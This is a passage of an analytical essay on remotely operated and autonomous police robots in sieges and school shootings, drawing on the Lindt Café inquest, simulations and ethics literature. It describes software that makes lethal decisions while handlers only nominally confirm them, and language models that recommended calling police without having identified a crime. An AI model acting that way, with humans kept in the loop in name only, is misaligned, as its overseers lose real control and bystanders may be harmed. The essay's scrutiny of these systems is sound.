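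The 15 seconds start only when someone raises the alarm, which may be well after the first shot. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that several teachers often press their buttons at once, so it can be hard to locate an attacker before he moves on. The drones can break some windows, but they can't get through a closed door unless somebody opens it.

That limitation is awkward for the company because its chief executive, Justin Marston, says Uvalde inspired the project, and the gunman there was behind a closed door. Marston could reply that the drones would have reached the gunman before he got behind it. But sceptics told The Washington Times (2025) that attackers might barricade themselves in rooms with children to keep the drones out. If they did, the drones would have turned a shooting into a hostage incident in a room they could not enter.

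The pilots first order the attacker through a loudspeaker to drop his gun. If he refuses, they can use sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, and finally ram him with a drone at up to 60 miles (about 97 kilometres) an hour. The 2025 version of the plan also included stun grenades. Wanebo cites a count of at least 50 Americans, including police officers, whom such grenades seriously injured, maimed or killed between 2000 and early 2015. Marston says the company does not plan to arm the drones with lethal weapons. Jacobs reports in *Florida school to deploy security drones designed to stop school shooters mid-attack* that Marston also acknowledges the drones could injure bystanders.

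The company's chief pilot, Christian Van Sloun, says the drones can go round every corner first "because we don't care if we get shot, we're metal and plastic". He compares it to cheating in a video game after you die. The pilots' safety may well make them bolder and calmer, but it doesn't protect anyone standing behind the drone. The EFF, the digital-rights group for which Guariglia writes, asks what happens if a gunman fires at a drone while children are fleeing behind it. Curtis Lavarello, another school security consultant, worries that a pilot might mistake a police officer for the attacker or hit a fleeing student.

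The rule on who must authorise force seems to have changed. In November 2025, The Washington Times reported that only a sworn school district officer could authorise any use of force against a shooter. In October 2026, Police1 reported that Marston had told USA Today the company would ask local police for permission to use force, but would not wait for it in an emergency.

Every school shooting is an emergency, so on Marston's account the pilots would never have to wait for permission during one. They would in effect have standing authority to act in an emergency, and would decide for themselves whether there was one. It is unclear who gave them that authority, since a company cannot create it by announcing that it will not wait. The pilots might instead rely on the ordinary right to defend other people, which needs no permission. But they would then be private employees using force in another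 state based on a video feed, perhaps in a corridor where armed deputies were also present.

Pilots have good reason not to wait for the school's officer, who may be running towards the gunfire, or dead. The school and the sheriff could agree in advance to let pilots use lights and sirens as soon as an alarm sounds, but to allow ramming only if a pilot sees someone shooting and has checked with any deputies who have arrived that the target is not one of them. Such a check is plausible because the sheriff's office in Deltona's county already trains its deputies to communicate with the pilots.

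The system is also some evidence for the worry about overuse. Jacobs reports that company leaders insist the drones would fly only during active shootings. Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the drones would not break up a schoolyard fight, but could respond if one of the students pulled a knife. A knife may justify pepper gel, but this is a looser condition than an active shooting. The company is also already developing similar systems for workplaces and places of worship.

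Nobody yet knows how the pilots would behave in a real attack. Marston acknowledged in October 2026 that the drones had never been used in a school shooting.

### A robot against a simulated school shooter

The best evidence that a robot could slow a school shooter comes from virtual reality. McClurg had 150 men from a university, with an average age of about 23, play the gunman in a virtual copy of Columbine High School. They had five minutes to shoot as many people as they could. The men were split into five groups of 30. One group met no robots, and each man in the other four groups met two, one on each floor.

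| What the robots did | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| No robots | 35.2 |
| Got in the gunman's way | 32.1 |
| Got in his way with siren and lights | 29.2 |
| Got in his way with siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 |
| Followed five metres behind with siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 |

The most effective robots reduced the number of victims by 46.6%, and smoke seems to account for most of that reduction. Adding a siren and lights made no statistically significant difference, but adding smoke to them did. Across all four robot groups the reduction was 25.5%, which was no longer significant once McClurg corrected for the number of comparisons.

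McClurg describes the group without robots as coming from an earlier study, so some of the 46.6% could reflect differences between the two sets of volunteers. The effect of the smoke is better supported, because it appears when comparing groups that all met robots. The simulation also favoured the robots, which had no faulty sensors or delays, and McClurg did not test a gunman who had learned to ignore or destroy them. Smoke might also slow down people trying to escape.

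These robots drove themselves, so the study did not test a distant pilot's judgement, but it does bear on whether killing is necessary. If smoke can nearly halve the number of victims, a handler whose robot carries both smoke and a rifle will have to explain why he chose the rifle.

Smoke would be much less useful in the pharmacy. It hampered gunmen who had to find and aim at people, but a man holding a woman by the collar can shoot her without seeing her. Smoke would also hide them both from the handler.

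## Delay and the case for letting the robot fire

A handler two kilometres away is safe but slower to react than an officer at the window. The picture takes time to reach him, his command takes time to get back, and he may have to ask a commander before he sends it. One way to avoid these delays is to let the robot fire on its own. How many hostages this would save depends on how often sieges go wrong because of slow reactions, and they also go wrong for other reasons.

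### When waiting stops helping

Waiting lets the police evacuate nearby buildings, study the floor plan, find out who the hostage-taker is and prepare an entry for when he is tired. Hostages sometimes escape in the meantime. *Time is your biggest tactic* (Roebuck, 2026) draws lessons about patience from a 16-hour standoff in Bakersfield, California, with ten hostages and suspected explosives.

But delay helps only if the police use the time, and a hostage-taker who does not expect to survive has little reason to bargain. A long siege may also give him the publicity he wants. Hostages who think nobody is coming may run and provoke the violence the police hoped to avoid.

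### The Lindt Café siege

On the morning of 15 December 2014, Man Haron Monis pulled out a sawn-off shotgun in the Lindt Café in central Sydney and took eighteen people hostage. He claimed to be acting for Islamic State and to have a bomb in his backpack. Police surrounded the café and tried to negotiate.

Five hostages escaped that afternoon, but the negotiations never made progress, according to the Coroners Court of New South Wales' *Inquest into the deaths arising from the Lindt Café siege* (2017). Monis refused to engage with the negotiators. Eight of the hostages' calls to the negotiators went unanswered, four of them probably because the whole team was in a handover briefing. Monis wanted the lights in the square outside turned off. The police could easily have agreed and asked for something in return, but nobody pursued the demand until after midnight.

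At 7.38 p.m. two police snipers in a building diagonally opposite saw part of the head of a man they took to be Monis, in a window about 50 metres away. He stayed there for about ten minutes. Both snipers thought they could not lawfully shoot, because he had not hurt anyone and did not seem about to. Their commanders understood the law the same way.

The coroner, Michael Barnes, disagreed. In New South Wales, a person may use force they believe is necessary to defend someone else or to end an unlawful deprivation of liberty, provided it is a reasonable response to the circumstances as they see them. Monis had a shotgun and perhaps a bomb, had threatened to kill people and would not negotiate. Barnes concluded that the police could lawfully have shot him from an early stage. He called the snipers' view of their powers "unduly restrictive" but did not criticise them for it, because an officer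 who gets the law wrong may lose their career or liberty.

The snipers' legal mistake probably did not prevent a rescue. One sniper was not certain that the man was Monis, and a flag in the window hid anyone sitting behind him. A bullet would also have had to pass through two panes of glass. Breaking the nearer pane might have alerted Monis, and would have left fine cracks in the glass that the sniper had to aim through. Barnes found the decision not to fire entirely reasonable.

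He recommended that the police minister consider changing the law, and the state parliament amended the Terrorism (Police Powers) Act later in 2017. Once the police commissioner has declared that the new provisions apply to a terrorist incident, officers may use lethal force if it is reasonably necessary, in the circumstances as they perceive them, to defend people under threat or to end their captivity. Officers do not have to show that a killing was imminent. The change would have settled the snipers' legal doubts, but not their doubts about the flag and the glass. Because it covers only terrorist incidents, it would not apply to an ordinary robber holding a woman in a pharmacy.

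### Ten minutes

At 2.03 a.m. six more hostages ran out, and Monis fired at the doorway as the last of them went through. The shot hit the glass above the door.

The police had already decided to storm the café if a hostage died or was seriously injured, or if either was imminent. This was in effect a release condition for an entry instead of a shot. But nobody had written down the part about imminence, and the overnight commander was also very worried about the bomb. A sensible condition became one that only a death could meet. At the inquest the commander accepted that he had felt unable to send officers in until somebody had been killed, although he later partly withdrew this.

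The commander wanted to know whether Monis had aimed at the hostages or over their heads, but he could not replay the video, and sound from the listening device in the café arrived at least three minutes late. At about 2.06 a.m. Monis made the café's manager, Tori Johnson, kneel with his hands on his head. A sniper saw this and probably tried to report it by radio, but the commanders did not hear him. They also did not learn that Monis had fired again at 2.11, though a negotiator outside had texted a colleague in the command post about it.

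At 2.13 a.m. Monis shot Johnson dead. Police stormed the café about a minute later, and two officers fired 22 shots and killed Monis. Fragments of police bullets also killed a hostage, Katrina Dawson, as SBS's *Snipers had no authority to shoot Monis* reports.

Barnes found that the police should have gone in soon after the first shot and that ten minutes was too long to wait. That seems right, because the commander could not have learned what Monis intended from anything he was waiting for. Going in earlier might have saved Johnson, but it is less clear that it would have saved Dawson, since any entry would have carried a similar risk. According to SBS's *Key aspects of Lindt siege police response*, Barnes found that the officers could not have seen Dawson sheltering on the floor.

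A robot with fast reactions would not necessarily have shortened those ten minutes. If its release condition had been "a hostage is dead or seriously injured", it would have waited for Johnson to die and then fired at once. If the condition had been "he fires towards a hostage", it could have fired at 2.03, but so could a human handler with the same authority and a clear view.

### How much time each step takes

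Suppose the man in the pharmacy does have a gun and starts shooting the people around him. The times in this table are invented.

| Step | Commander must approve | Handler has standing authority | Robot fires alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture reaches handler | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | – |
| Handler reacts | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | – |
| Commander approves | 8 s | – | – |
| Command returns and robot fires | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | – |
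| Total | 9.4 s | 1.4 s | 0.2 s |
| Chance of a death in that time | 27% | 4.6% | 0.7% |

The last row assumes that he kills at a steady average rate of one person every 30 seconds, so the chance of at least one death within t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/30).

Giving the handler standing authority reduces the chance of a death by about 22 percentage points. Removing the handler as well reduces it by only about 4 more points. So about 85% of the possible improvement comes from dropping the requirement for the commander's approval, and a department can do that while a person still decides whether to fire.

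Approval may take longer than eight seconds. At the Lindt Café, according to the Coroners Court of New South Wales, a sniper reported "hostage down" at 2.13.37 a.m. The order to enter went out over the radio 15 seconds later but did not get through, and another officer repeated it 17 seconds after that. In the example, a gunman who kept shooting for those 32 seconds would have about a 66% chance of killing someone else.

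The steady rate is a reasonable simplification for a man firing around a shop, but misleading when he already has a gun to a hostage's head, because the police then have to prevent his first shot. If he gives half a second's warning, the handler will be too late even with standing authority, and only an autonomous robot has a chance. The table therefore understates that robot's advantage in such a case. But if he prepares for several minutes, as Monis did after making Johnson kneel, even a delay of 9.4 seconds is short enough.

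### Link delay

The link delays in the table are guesses, because police forces and manufacturers seldom publish the full delay between something happening in front of a robot's camera and the robot carrying out a command in response. Military crews who fly drones by satellite can face a delay of a second or more, but a police robot on a local radio link should have a shorter one.

Longer delays would not change the main result. If the picture took a second to arrive, and the command and shot took another, the chance of a death would rise from 4.6% to about 8.9% for a handler with standing authority. That is still much lower than the 27% for a handler who has to wait for approval over a fast link.

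Link delay is more dangerous for aiming. With the original numbers, the handler sees the room as it was 0.3 seconds ago, and the robot fires 0.3 seconds after he presses the trigger. Even if he reacted instantly, the shot would come 0.6 seconds after the moment he was looking at. A hostage's head moving at half a metre a second would travel 30 centimetres in that time, enough to put it in the line of fire.

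Software on the robot could help without deciding whom to kill. It could keep the weapon pointed at the man the handler has chosen, and cancel the shot if the woman moves in front of him. Letting a machine withhold a shot is much easier to defend than letting it fire. The software might still cancel a shot that would have saved her, so the police would have to test how often that happened.

### The argument from speed

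The case for an autonomous robot is strongest when a hostage-taker may kill almost without warning. It runs as follows:

1. Some hostage-takers kill with less than a second's warning.
2. No person can act in that time.
3. A robot can reliably recognise the moment.
4. Nothing less than lethal force would stop the killing.
5. So the police should authorise the robot to fire on its own.

The first premise is true. Monis fired at the escaping hostages moments after they began to run, and might have killed one of them if he had aimed slightly lower. But not all killings are so sudden. Louisa Hope, the only surviving hostage who could describe Johnson's death, said Monis breathed heavily and shifted his gun as if preparing himself, stopped, and then did it again before he fired. Police would need to know how often hostage-takers kill without such a build-up, and there seems to be no good count.

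The second premise is true only if the handler waits for the man's finger to move before firing. If negotiation has failed, the handler can fire sooner, because a gun held to a hostage's head is already an imminent threat.

However, this reply leads to the best argument for the robot. Because the handler is slow, he has to shoot while the hostage-taker might still change his mind. A machine that needed only 0.2 seconds could wait until the man began to pull the trigger, so it could spare hostage-takers who would have surrendered. This is a serious advantage for anyone who thinks a psychotic hostage-taker keeps his right to life.

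But the advantage depends on the third premise. The machine would have to distinguish a man tightening his finger on the trigger from a man adjusting his grip, and it is far from clear that it could. It would also need to see his hand, and faster computing would not help if the view were blocked, as it was in Sydney, where the snipers could not see past a flag.

The fourth premise is often true when the gun is at someone's head, because a siren or a flash might startle the gunman into firing. Distraction can also hinder the police. At the Lindt Café, two of the eleven flashbang grenades that officers threw went off in the foyer and delayed one of the entry teams. But lethal force may not work quickly enough either. The snipers wanted a shot that would incapacitate Monis instantly, so that he could not set off a bomb. A robot may fire in time and still fail to save the hostage if it hits the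 gunman in the shoulder as he starts to squeeze the trigger.

Even if all four premises are true of some incidents, the conclusion does not follow. The police have to switch the robot on before they know whether theirs is one of those incidents, and in any other incident it may shoot the wrong person.

Suppose that the hostage-taker starts shooting in one in 10 hostage incidents, at the steady rate in the example. Compared with a handler who has standing authority, the autonomous robot would prevent a death in about one incident in 250. It would do more harm than good if it also killed an innocent person more than once in every 250 incidents in which the handler would have held fire. If a killing by the robot counts three times as much as a death it fails to prevent, the limit is about one in 770.

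The result is very different if those 10 men shoot a hostage in the head with half a second's warning. If the robot saved half the hostages, it would prevent five deaths in 100 incidents. Killing one innocent person in every 20 incidents would cancel that gain, and most people would rightly find that error rate intolerable. Still, the case for autonomy depends much more on how common such sudden killings are than on saving a second or so in an ordinary shooting.

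The law may also be an obstacle to autonomous firing. Under a principle that the Coroners Court of New South Wales traces to a 1906 case, only the officer who uses lethal force can decide to use it. He may rely on what colleagues tell him, but nobody can direct him to shoot. A handler with standing authority fits this principle well. If an autonomous robot fires, it is hard to say which officer decided the shot was necessary, since nobody may have been considering it at the time.

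A narrower proposal avoids some of these problems. The handler would first confirm that the object is a gun, that the man is holding the woman hostage and that nothing gentler is likely to work. The handler would then hold down a switch that lets the robot fire if the man starts to pull the trigger, and release the switch if the man lowers the gun. The robot would still be autonomous, but only in timing the shot. This is the most defensible form of the argument from speed, but the handler could not correct a mistake about timing. If the robot mistook a twitch for a trigger pull, it would fire in 0.2 seconds, before the picture of the twitch reached the handler.

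### RoboCop's hesitation

The film *RoboCop* (2014) depicts a version of this choice. A company has put Alex Murphy, a badly injured policeman, into a mostly mechanical body and tests him against one of its robots in a simulated hostage rescue. Murphy is slower because he hesitates. The scientist in charge of him then changes his programming so that software takes over in combat while Murphy believes he is still making the decisions.

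The thought experiment is more useful if one of the men in the simulation appears to be armed but is holding a phone. If every target is a real gunman, hesitation can only waste time, and the robot is bound to look better. If some targets are innocent, Murphy may be slower partly because he needs time to notice that they are. A police department that compared handlers with an autonomous robot would have to include harmless people in the test and record wrongful shots as well as response times.

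The change to Murphy's programming also suggests how a department might keep a human decision in name only. Suppose the robot puts a box around the man in the pharmacy, labels him "hostile", and gives the handler half a second to press "confirm". A handler who needs 0.8 seconds just to react cannot check the label in that time, so he will either miss the chance to fire or learn to press the button before he has looked. The department could then claim that a person had authorised every shot, although the software had made every decision. The department would be more honest if it called the robot autonomous and defended it on those terms, or if it gave the handler enough time to judge and accepted that he will sometimes be too late.

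### If the link fails

A link can also fail completely. After the Dallas bombing, Urgent Communications' *‘Bomb robot’ usage in Dallas underscores importance of mission-critical data* argued that operators of such robots need the utmost confidence in their connection to the machine. But a concrete wall may block the signal, and a hostage-taker may be able to jam it, so the police have to decide beforehand what the robot will do if it loses contact.

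If the link failed, letting the robot fire on its own when its release condition arose would give it the most power when nobody could see what it was doing or call it off. If the man in the pharmacy surrendered, the handler could not tell the robot. A department that thought the robot too unreliable to fire on its own while the link worked would have no reason to trust it more after the link failed.

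The robot could instead carry out the last command it received. That would be dangerous too, because a command to fire may arrive late, after the man has put down his gun. If a command to fire is lost, the hostage remains in the danger she was already in, but if a command to stop is lost, the robot may kill a man whom the police had decided to spare.

The better default is to hold fire. Each command should carry the time the handler sent it, and the robot should discard any that is more than, say, half a second old. The weapon should also lock whenever the robot loses the handler's signal. The robot should then keep recording but stay still, since an unexpected movement might frighten the hostage-taker.

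This default will sometimes result in a hostage's death. In ending A, the link might fail just as the man raises the gun. Police can reduce that risk with a second radio channel or, for a ground robot, a cable. They can also keep an officer with a rifle in position, so that the woman's rescue does not depend on one connection.

The link between the handler and his colleagues also matters. The failures at the Lindt Café were in ordinary police radio, and Barnes thought officers could have prevented some of them by asking for acknowledgements and repeating any message that got none. In North Miami, Aledda asked a supervisor whether to fire and nobody answered. If a handler needs the commander's approval, a dead radio has the same effect as a refusal. The police should therefore tell the handler, before he takes the controls, whether he may fire if the commander does not reply.

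## Whether a machine's judgement can take the place of a person's

The argument from speed works only if a robot can recognise when the police have to shoot a hostage-taker. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks machines could eventually follow the rules on lethal force better than people do. Some of his critics doubt this. Others think it would be wrong to let a machine decide to kill someone even if it never made a mistake.

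### A robot without fear or anger

Arkin was writing about soldiers, but a version of his argument applies to police:

1. People often break the rules on force because they are frightened or angry, or because they see what they expect to see.
2. A robot feels no fear or anger and does not need to protect itself.
3. A robot could otherwise apply the rules at least as accurately as a person.
4. So a robot would break the rules less often.

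The first premise is plausible. Officers who think they are in danger can panic, and the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of new technology, suggests this may be why a police officer killed the motorist Philando Castile in Minnesota in 2016. Arkin also worries about "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into a story they already believe. In North Miami, Aledda had heard there was a man with a gun, and he mistook a toy truck for one.

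The second premise, that a robot does not need to protect itself, is true, but it supports autonomy less than it seems to, because a handler two kilometres away does not need to protect himself either. In 2014, police in Albuquerque used a robot controlled by a person to release a chemical agent in a motel room where an armed man had barricaded himself, and the man surrendered. A commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, mentions the case and argues that robots could let police use less force and bring more suspects to trial.

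A handler may still be angry, particularly if the man has just shot a colleague. Arkin's own work suggests a remedy. He designed an "ethical governor", software that blocks any shot that would break the rules. A department could put one on a remotely operated robot, which would then fire only if the handler gave the command and the software did not block it. That would restrain an angry handler without letting the robot fire on its own.

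The third premise matters most, and Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt it. Software may miss a tone of voice or a facial expression that would show an officer whether a threat is serious. Officers can often read a man's intentions because they are human too. The man may also not know how to behave in front of an armed robot, which may mistake his fear for aggression.

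This last problem is serious because the robot would cause the behaviour it then treated as a threat. A remotely operated robot would frighten an innocent man just as much, but its handler would at least understand why the man was flinching.

Human Rights Watch is less convincing when it calls many of its concerns about these machines "intrinsic and immutable". In 2025 it saw little prospect of an autonomous weapon being able to defuse a standoff as a person could. AI systems already hold long spoken conversations, and one could presumably talk to a hostage-taker through the robot's loudspeaker. It might do so badly, but police could test that in exercises, so the question shouldn't be settled by definition.

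Robots' mistakes would also be less varied than people's. Aledda fired in North Miami, but the officers around him did not. Robots running the same software might all mistake the same phone for a gun until somebody corrected the fault. Correcting every robot at once would be easier than retraining thousands of officers, but it might take a death to reveal the fault.

### What gun detectors have got wrong

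American schools already use software that looks for guns in camera footage, and its failures suggest mistakes an autonomous robot might make.

On 20 October 2025, a sixteen-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, after football practice. He had been eating a bag of crisps. Software from the company Omnilert flagged the bag as a possible gun. The student later said he had been holding it with both hands and one finger out. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert, saw no weapon and cancelled it. The principal, who apparently did not know about the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the student, searched him and found nothing dangerous.

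The software made the first mistake, and the people checking its alerts caught it. The police came anyway because the correction did not reach the principal in time, much as Bernadeau's radio message did not reach Aledda. Omnilert said that its system had worked as intended, since it had passed the image to people for checking. That is a fair defence of a camera that raises alarms, but it would not justify a robot that fires in response to them, because nobody can cancel a shot after a review.

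Human reviewers don't always catch the mistake. Another company, ZeroEyes, has its staff check each image before it sends an alert. In December 2025, a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, still went into lockdown after the company's system flagged a student who was dressed as a soldier and carrying a clarinet like a rifle.

The software can also miss a real gun. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a girl in the cafeteria. The school had Omnilert's software, but the school district said the gunman had been too far from the cameras for it to recognise his weapon. It raised an alarm later, when armed officers came into view. A robot programmed to shoot anyone holding a gun could have been more dangerous to those officers than to the attacker.

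We cannot tell from these incidents how often the software is wrong, because the press reports failures but not the days when nothing happens. There seems to be no good independent count of errors. The police also cannot rely on the software's confidence score. When Colledanchise showed a commercial object-recognition service a printed picture of a fire extinguisher in 2021, the service identified a fire extinguisher with 94% confidence. Newer systems may be harder to fool, but a score of 94% still does not necessarily mean that the software is right 94% of the time.

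Even a perfect gun detector would not be enough in the pharmacy. It would prevent the robot from shooting the man in ending B, but the robot could still shoot an innocent customer with a licensed pistol. To tell that customer from a hostage-taker, the robot would have to judge what he intends.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how well current AI models judge whether to shoot in incidents like this one. In the closest experiment, from 2024, Jain, Calacci and Wilson showed home-security videos to three language models and asked whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. The models often recommended calling the police even when they had not identified a crime. Those models are badly out of date, and calling the police is a much smaller step than killing someone. But the experiment suggests that a model may describe a scene correctly and still recommend the wrong response.

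A useful test would show trained handlers and current models the same incidents, including versions that differ in only one detail, such as whether an object is a gun or a phone, or whether the man is black or white. Human Rights Watch warns that software can inherit bias from its developers or training data, and that people with disabilities may be at particular risk. Officers can also misread a disabled person, as Aledda did, so the test has to cover both human and machine errors.

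### Whether a person must consider this man

Suppose a robot passed every such test. The philosopher Peter Asaro would still object to letting it decide. Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don’t Shoot!*, starts from the fact that the state authorises police to use lethal force to protect people from an immediate threat, and considers the ethical problems of building robots that do so. His broader argument about autonomous killing runs roughly as follows:

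1. The state may not kill anyone arbitrarily.
2. A killing is arbitrary unless somebody has considered this person and his circumstances and judged that killing him is necessary.
3. A machine cannot consider a person in the required sense.
4. So the state may not leave the decision to a machine.

Christof Heyns, a South African human-rights lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, thought this question mattered even more in policing than in war. Soldiers may generally kill people for belonging to the enemy's forces, even while they are asleep. Police may kill a hostage-taker only to stop what he is about to do, and only if nothing gentler would work. They also have a duty to protect the public, including the hostage-taker. According to Common Dreams (2014), Heyns told a UN committee that the right to life and human dignity must come before any advantage police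 might gain from unmanned weapons.

American courts have considered a simpler version of this problem. In 1974 the California Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had rigged a pistol to fire at anyone who opened his garage door. The pistol had shot a teenage burglar in the face. Under an older rule, the owner of a trap gun could escape liability if he would have been entitled to shoot had he been there. The court refused to apply that rule in a criminal case, reasoning that someone who is present may realise that he does not need to shoot, whereas deadly mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion". An autonomous robot would have more discretion than a trap gun, and it would be used to save a hostage's life rather than to protect property. But the court's reason still applies to the extent that the robot cannot notice what a person would.

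The argument has an uncomfortable result in ending A if the man gives half a second's warning before he shoots, so that only an autonomous robot can save the woman. If every killing requires a person to deliberate at the time, the police must let her die so that no robot kills her attacker before a person has thought about him. If he is a robber who means to kill her, it is hard to see what he could complain about, since any handler who had thought about him would also have fired.

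Asaro and Heyns could answer that the police have to choose a procedure before they know whether they are in ending A or ending B. In B, somebody who stopped to consider the man might notice that he was holding the woman up. This is a good reply, but it depends on deliberation preventing mistakes. If the robot made fewer mistakes than a person, the same reasoning would favour the robot.

To avoid this, a defender has to say that deliberation matters even when it would change nothing. The usual reason is human dignity. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) examines the claim that autonomous killing offends dignity and so breaks international law. Human Rights Watch makes this claim, arguing that an algorithm reduces its target to data points and that a machine cannot understand the value of a life.

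I do not find this persuasive for the robber. A police marksman also sees him only as a shape in a telescopic sight, and a tired handler who presses a button out of habit shows him little respect. The psychotic hostage-taker has a better claim, because he may have done nothing to lose his right to life. If the police are going to kill him anyway, they owe him at least a person who is looking for a reason not to. But they must also weigh his claim against that of the woman, who has done nothing wrong either.

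Another reply is that a person has already deliberated, because whoever wrote the release condition decided that the police may shoot men who hold guns to hostages' heads. Legislators make the same kind of general decision when they define a crime, but a court must still hold a trial to decide whether the statute fits a particular man. In the pharmacy, an autonomous robot would have to decide alone whether this man is the kind of man the condition was about.

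### Killing for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser have two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that nobody can write down morality as a complete set of rules, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes go wrong in ways that a decent person would not.

Spagnolo (2017), in *Human rights implications of autonomous weapon systems in domestic law enforcement*, recalls Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. In ending A the robot breaks this law whether it fires and injures the man or holds fire and lets him kill the woman. Someone could add an exception for hostage-takers, then another for hostage-takers who are surrendering, but it isn't obvious when the list would be complete.

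This objection has weakened since 2015. Modern AI systems learn from examples rather than following rules that someone has written out in full. A learned system might handle an unusual case better than any list of exceptions. But its developers may be unable to say what it has learned, so the police could not check the rule before relying on it.

The second objection is supposed to hold even if the machine always chooses correctly. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser ask the reader to imagine a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war and kills only people he is permitted to kill, but is not motivated by moral reasons at all. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to fight, even though a good soldier would have killed the same people. The three philosophers think an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath because it cannot act for moral reasons. They extend the argument to police officers,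 whose intentions they think matter morally even when the officers are carrying out official duties.

We can easily test the objection on ending A by supposing that the only officer with a clear shot hates the hostage-taker's ethnic group and has been hoping for an excuse to kill one of its members. The man raises the gun to the woman's head, and the officer shoots him. The officer's motive is vile, and his department should dismiss him if it finds out. But it would have been absurd for the commander to order him to hold fire and let the woman die because he would be saving her for the wrong reason. Much of the unease about such an officer also comes from fear of what he would do in ending B, where his hatred might make him think he sees a gun.

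Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can accept this. They do not call for an absolute ban, and they say other considerations could outweigh their objection, for example if the machine made far fewer mistakes than people. So the objection is a reason to prefer a human decision when the person and the machine are about equally reliable, but only a weak reason if that preference would let a hostage die.

It is also unclear whether the robot is more like a bad officer or his rifle. Nobody objects to a rifle because it has no motives. The three philosophers would say that the robot, unlike the rifle, chooses whom to kill. By that reasoning, a landmine that could recognise and spare children would be open to an objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine, because it would be choosing whom to kill without acting for moral reasons. They accept this odd conclusion, and add that such a mine might still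 be better overall. I think the example counts against them, because if learning to spare children makes a machine morally worse in some respect, that respect cannot be very important.

### Meaningful human control over an hour-old instruction

Many people who want to keep machines from deciding to kill call for "meaningful human control", which means a person should understand, direct and be answerable for each use of force. Human Rights Watch lists conditions that would help achieve this, such as an operator who understands how the system works, a system that behaves predictably, and limits on where, for how long and against what it may operate.

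The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give a more exact account, with two conditions they call tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts change, its behaviour should change too. Tracing requires that the system's actions can be traced back to at least one person who understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its actions.

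Neither condition requires a person to pull the trigger. An autonomous robot could in principle meet both, and a remotely operated one could fail them, for instance if its handler fired based on a frozen video image.

Suppose at two o'clock the handler in the pharmacy case sets the release condition "he raises a gun to her head", switches on the robot's autonomous mode and goes to brief the commander. At three o'clock the man tells the negotiator he will give up. He takes the pistol by the barrel and lifts it past the woman's face to put it on a high shelf. The robot detects a gun beside her head and fires.

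The robot did what the handler told it to do but failed the tracking condition. The handler wanted to save the woman from a man who was about to shoot her, and by three o'clock that threat had ended. A human marksman with the same instruction would probably have held fire, because he would have known its purpose and might have heard that the man was surrendering.

The police could add "unless he has agreed to surrender" and let the negotiator send that fact to the robot. This would help, but they would have to think of every such change in advance. They might not foresee, for example, that the woman could take the gun from him, or that he could hold it to his own head just behind hers.

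The handler might still satisfy the tracing condition. If he knew how often the software mistakes other objects for guns, knew that it could not recognise a surrender, and accepted that he would be responsible for what it did, then the shot traces back to someone who understood it. An afternoon's training and a sales brochure would not give him that understanding. Nor is it enough for the developer to understand the software and the commander to know the pharmacy if no one involved can put the two together. The condition also becomes harder to meet if the handler goes off duty and his replacement never learns exactly which settings he chose.

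An hour-old release condition can pass the tracing test, but it will usually fail the tracking test in a hostage incident, because too much can change in an hour. One remedy is to make the robot's authority to fire expire unless the handler looks at the scene and renews the condition every thirty seconds. The robot would then respond to reasons up to thirty seconds old, which is still too old if the hostage-taker has since surrendered. The proposal in which the handler holds down a switch while the robot times the shot does better on tracking, because he can let go as soon as he has a reason to.

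Having a person press the button does not guarantee human control either. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) try to measure how much a person working with a machine contributes to the outcome. They find that the contribution is often small even when the person has a major role, and conclude that broad policies of keeping humans "in the loop" are misleading.

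Their measure comes from information theory. In a simple form, the person's share is

H(outcome | machine's recommendation) ÷ H(outcome)

where H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The top line is the uncertainty that remains about whether the robot will fire once somebody knows what the software recommended. If there is none left, the handler has added nothing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software recommends firing in half of all scenes. If the handler follows its recommendation 99% of the time, whether or not it recommends firing, his share of the decision is about 8%. If he follows it 95% of the time, his share is about 29%. A department whose handlers almost never disagree with the software should therefore worry that the software is making the decisions.

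But the measure doesn't reliably show whether a handler is exercising good control. A handler who ignored the software and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. One who checked every scene carefully, and agreed with the software because it was nearly always right, would get the same 8% as one who never looked. To tell the last two apart, the department would have to insert recommendations it knew were wrong and see which handler noticed. It could do this in training, where no one could be shot.

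### The state of international law

No treaty specifically bans autonomous police weapons. The main authority is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids states from arbitrarily depriving anyone of life. According to Human Rights Watch, the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the covenant, said in its General Comment 36 that autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement raise difficult legal and ethical questions. The committee also said that states should not develop and use such weapons, in war or in peace, unless their use has been shown to conform with the right to life.

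This is a condition rather than a ban. A police department that wants an autonomous robot bears the burden of proof, and no department could meet it on the present evidence about gun detectors, though one with much better evidence might. The committee was stricter in General Comment 37, on peaceful assembly, which says that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons against people at an assembly. That rule does not protect a man alone with a hostage in a pharmacy.

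Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that covers policing as well as war. It would ban autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control and those that target people. The second ban would rule out an autonomous robot in the pharmacy even if Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were satisfied with it. The treaty's effect on a robot that only times the shot is less clear. The handler has chosen the man, so the robot does not select a target, but it decides when to fire, and Human Rights Watch counts choosing when to use force among the things a person should control.

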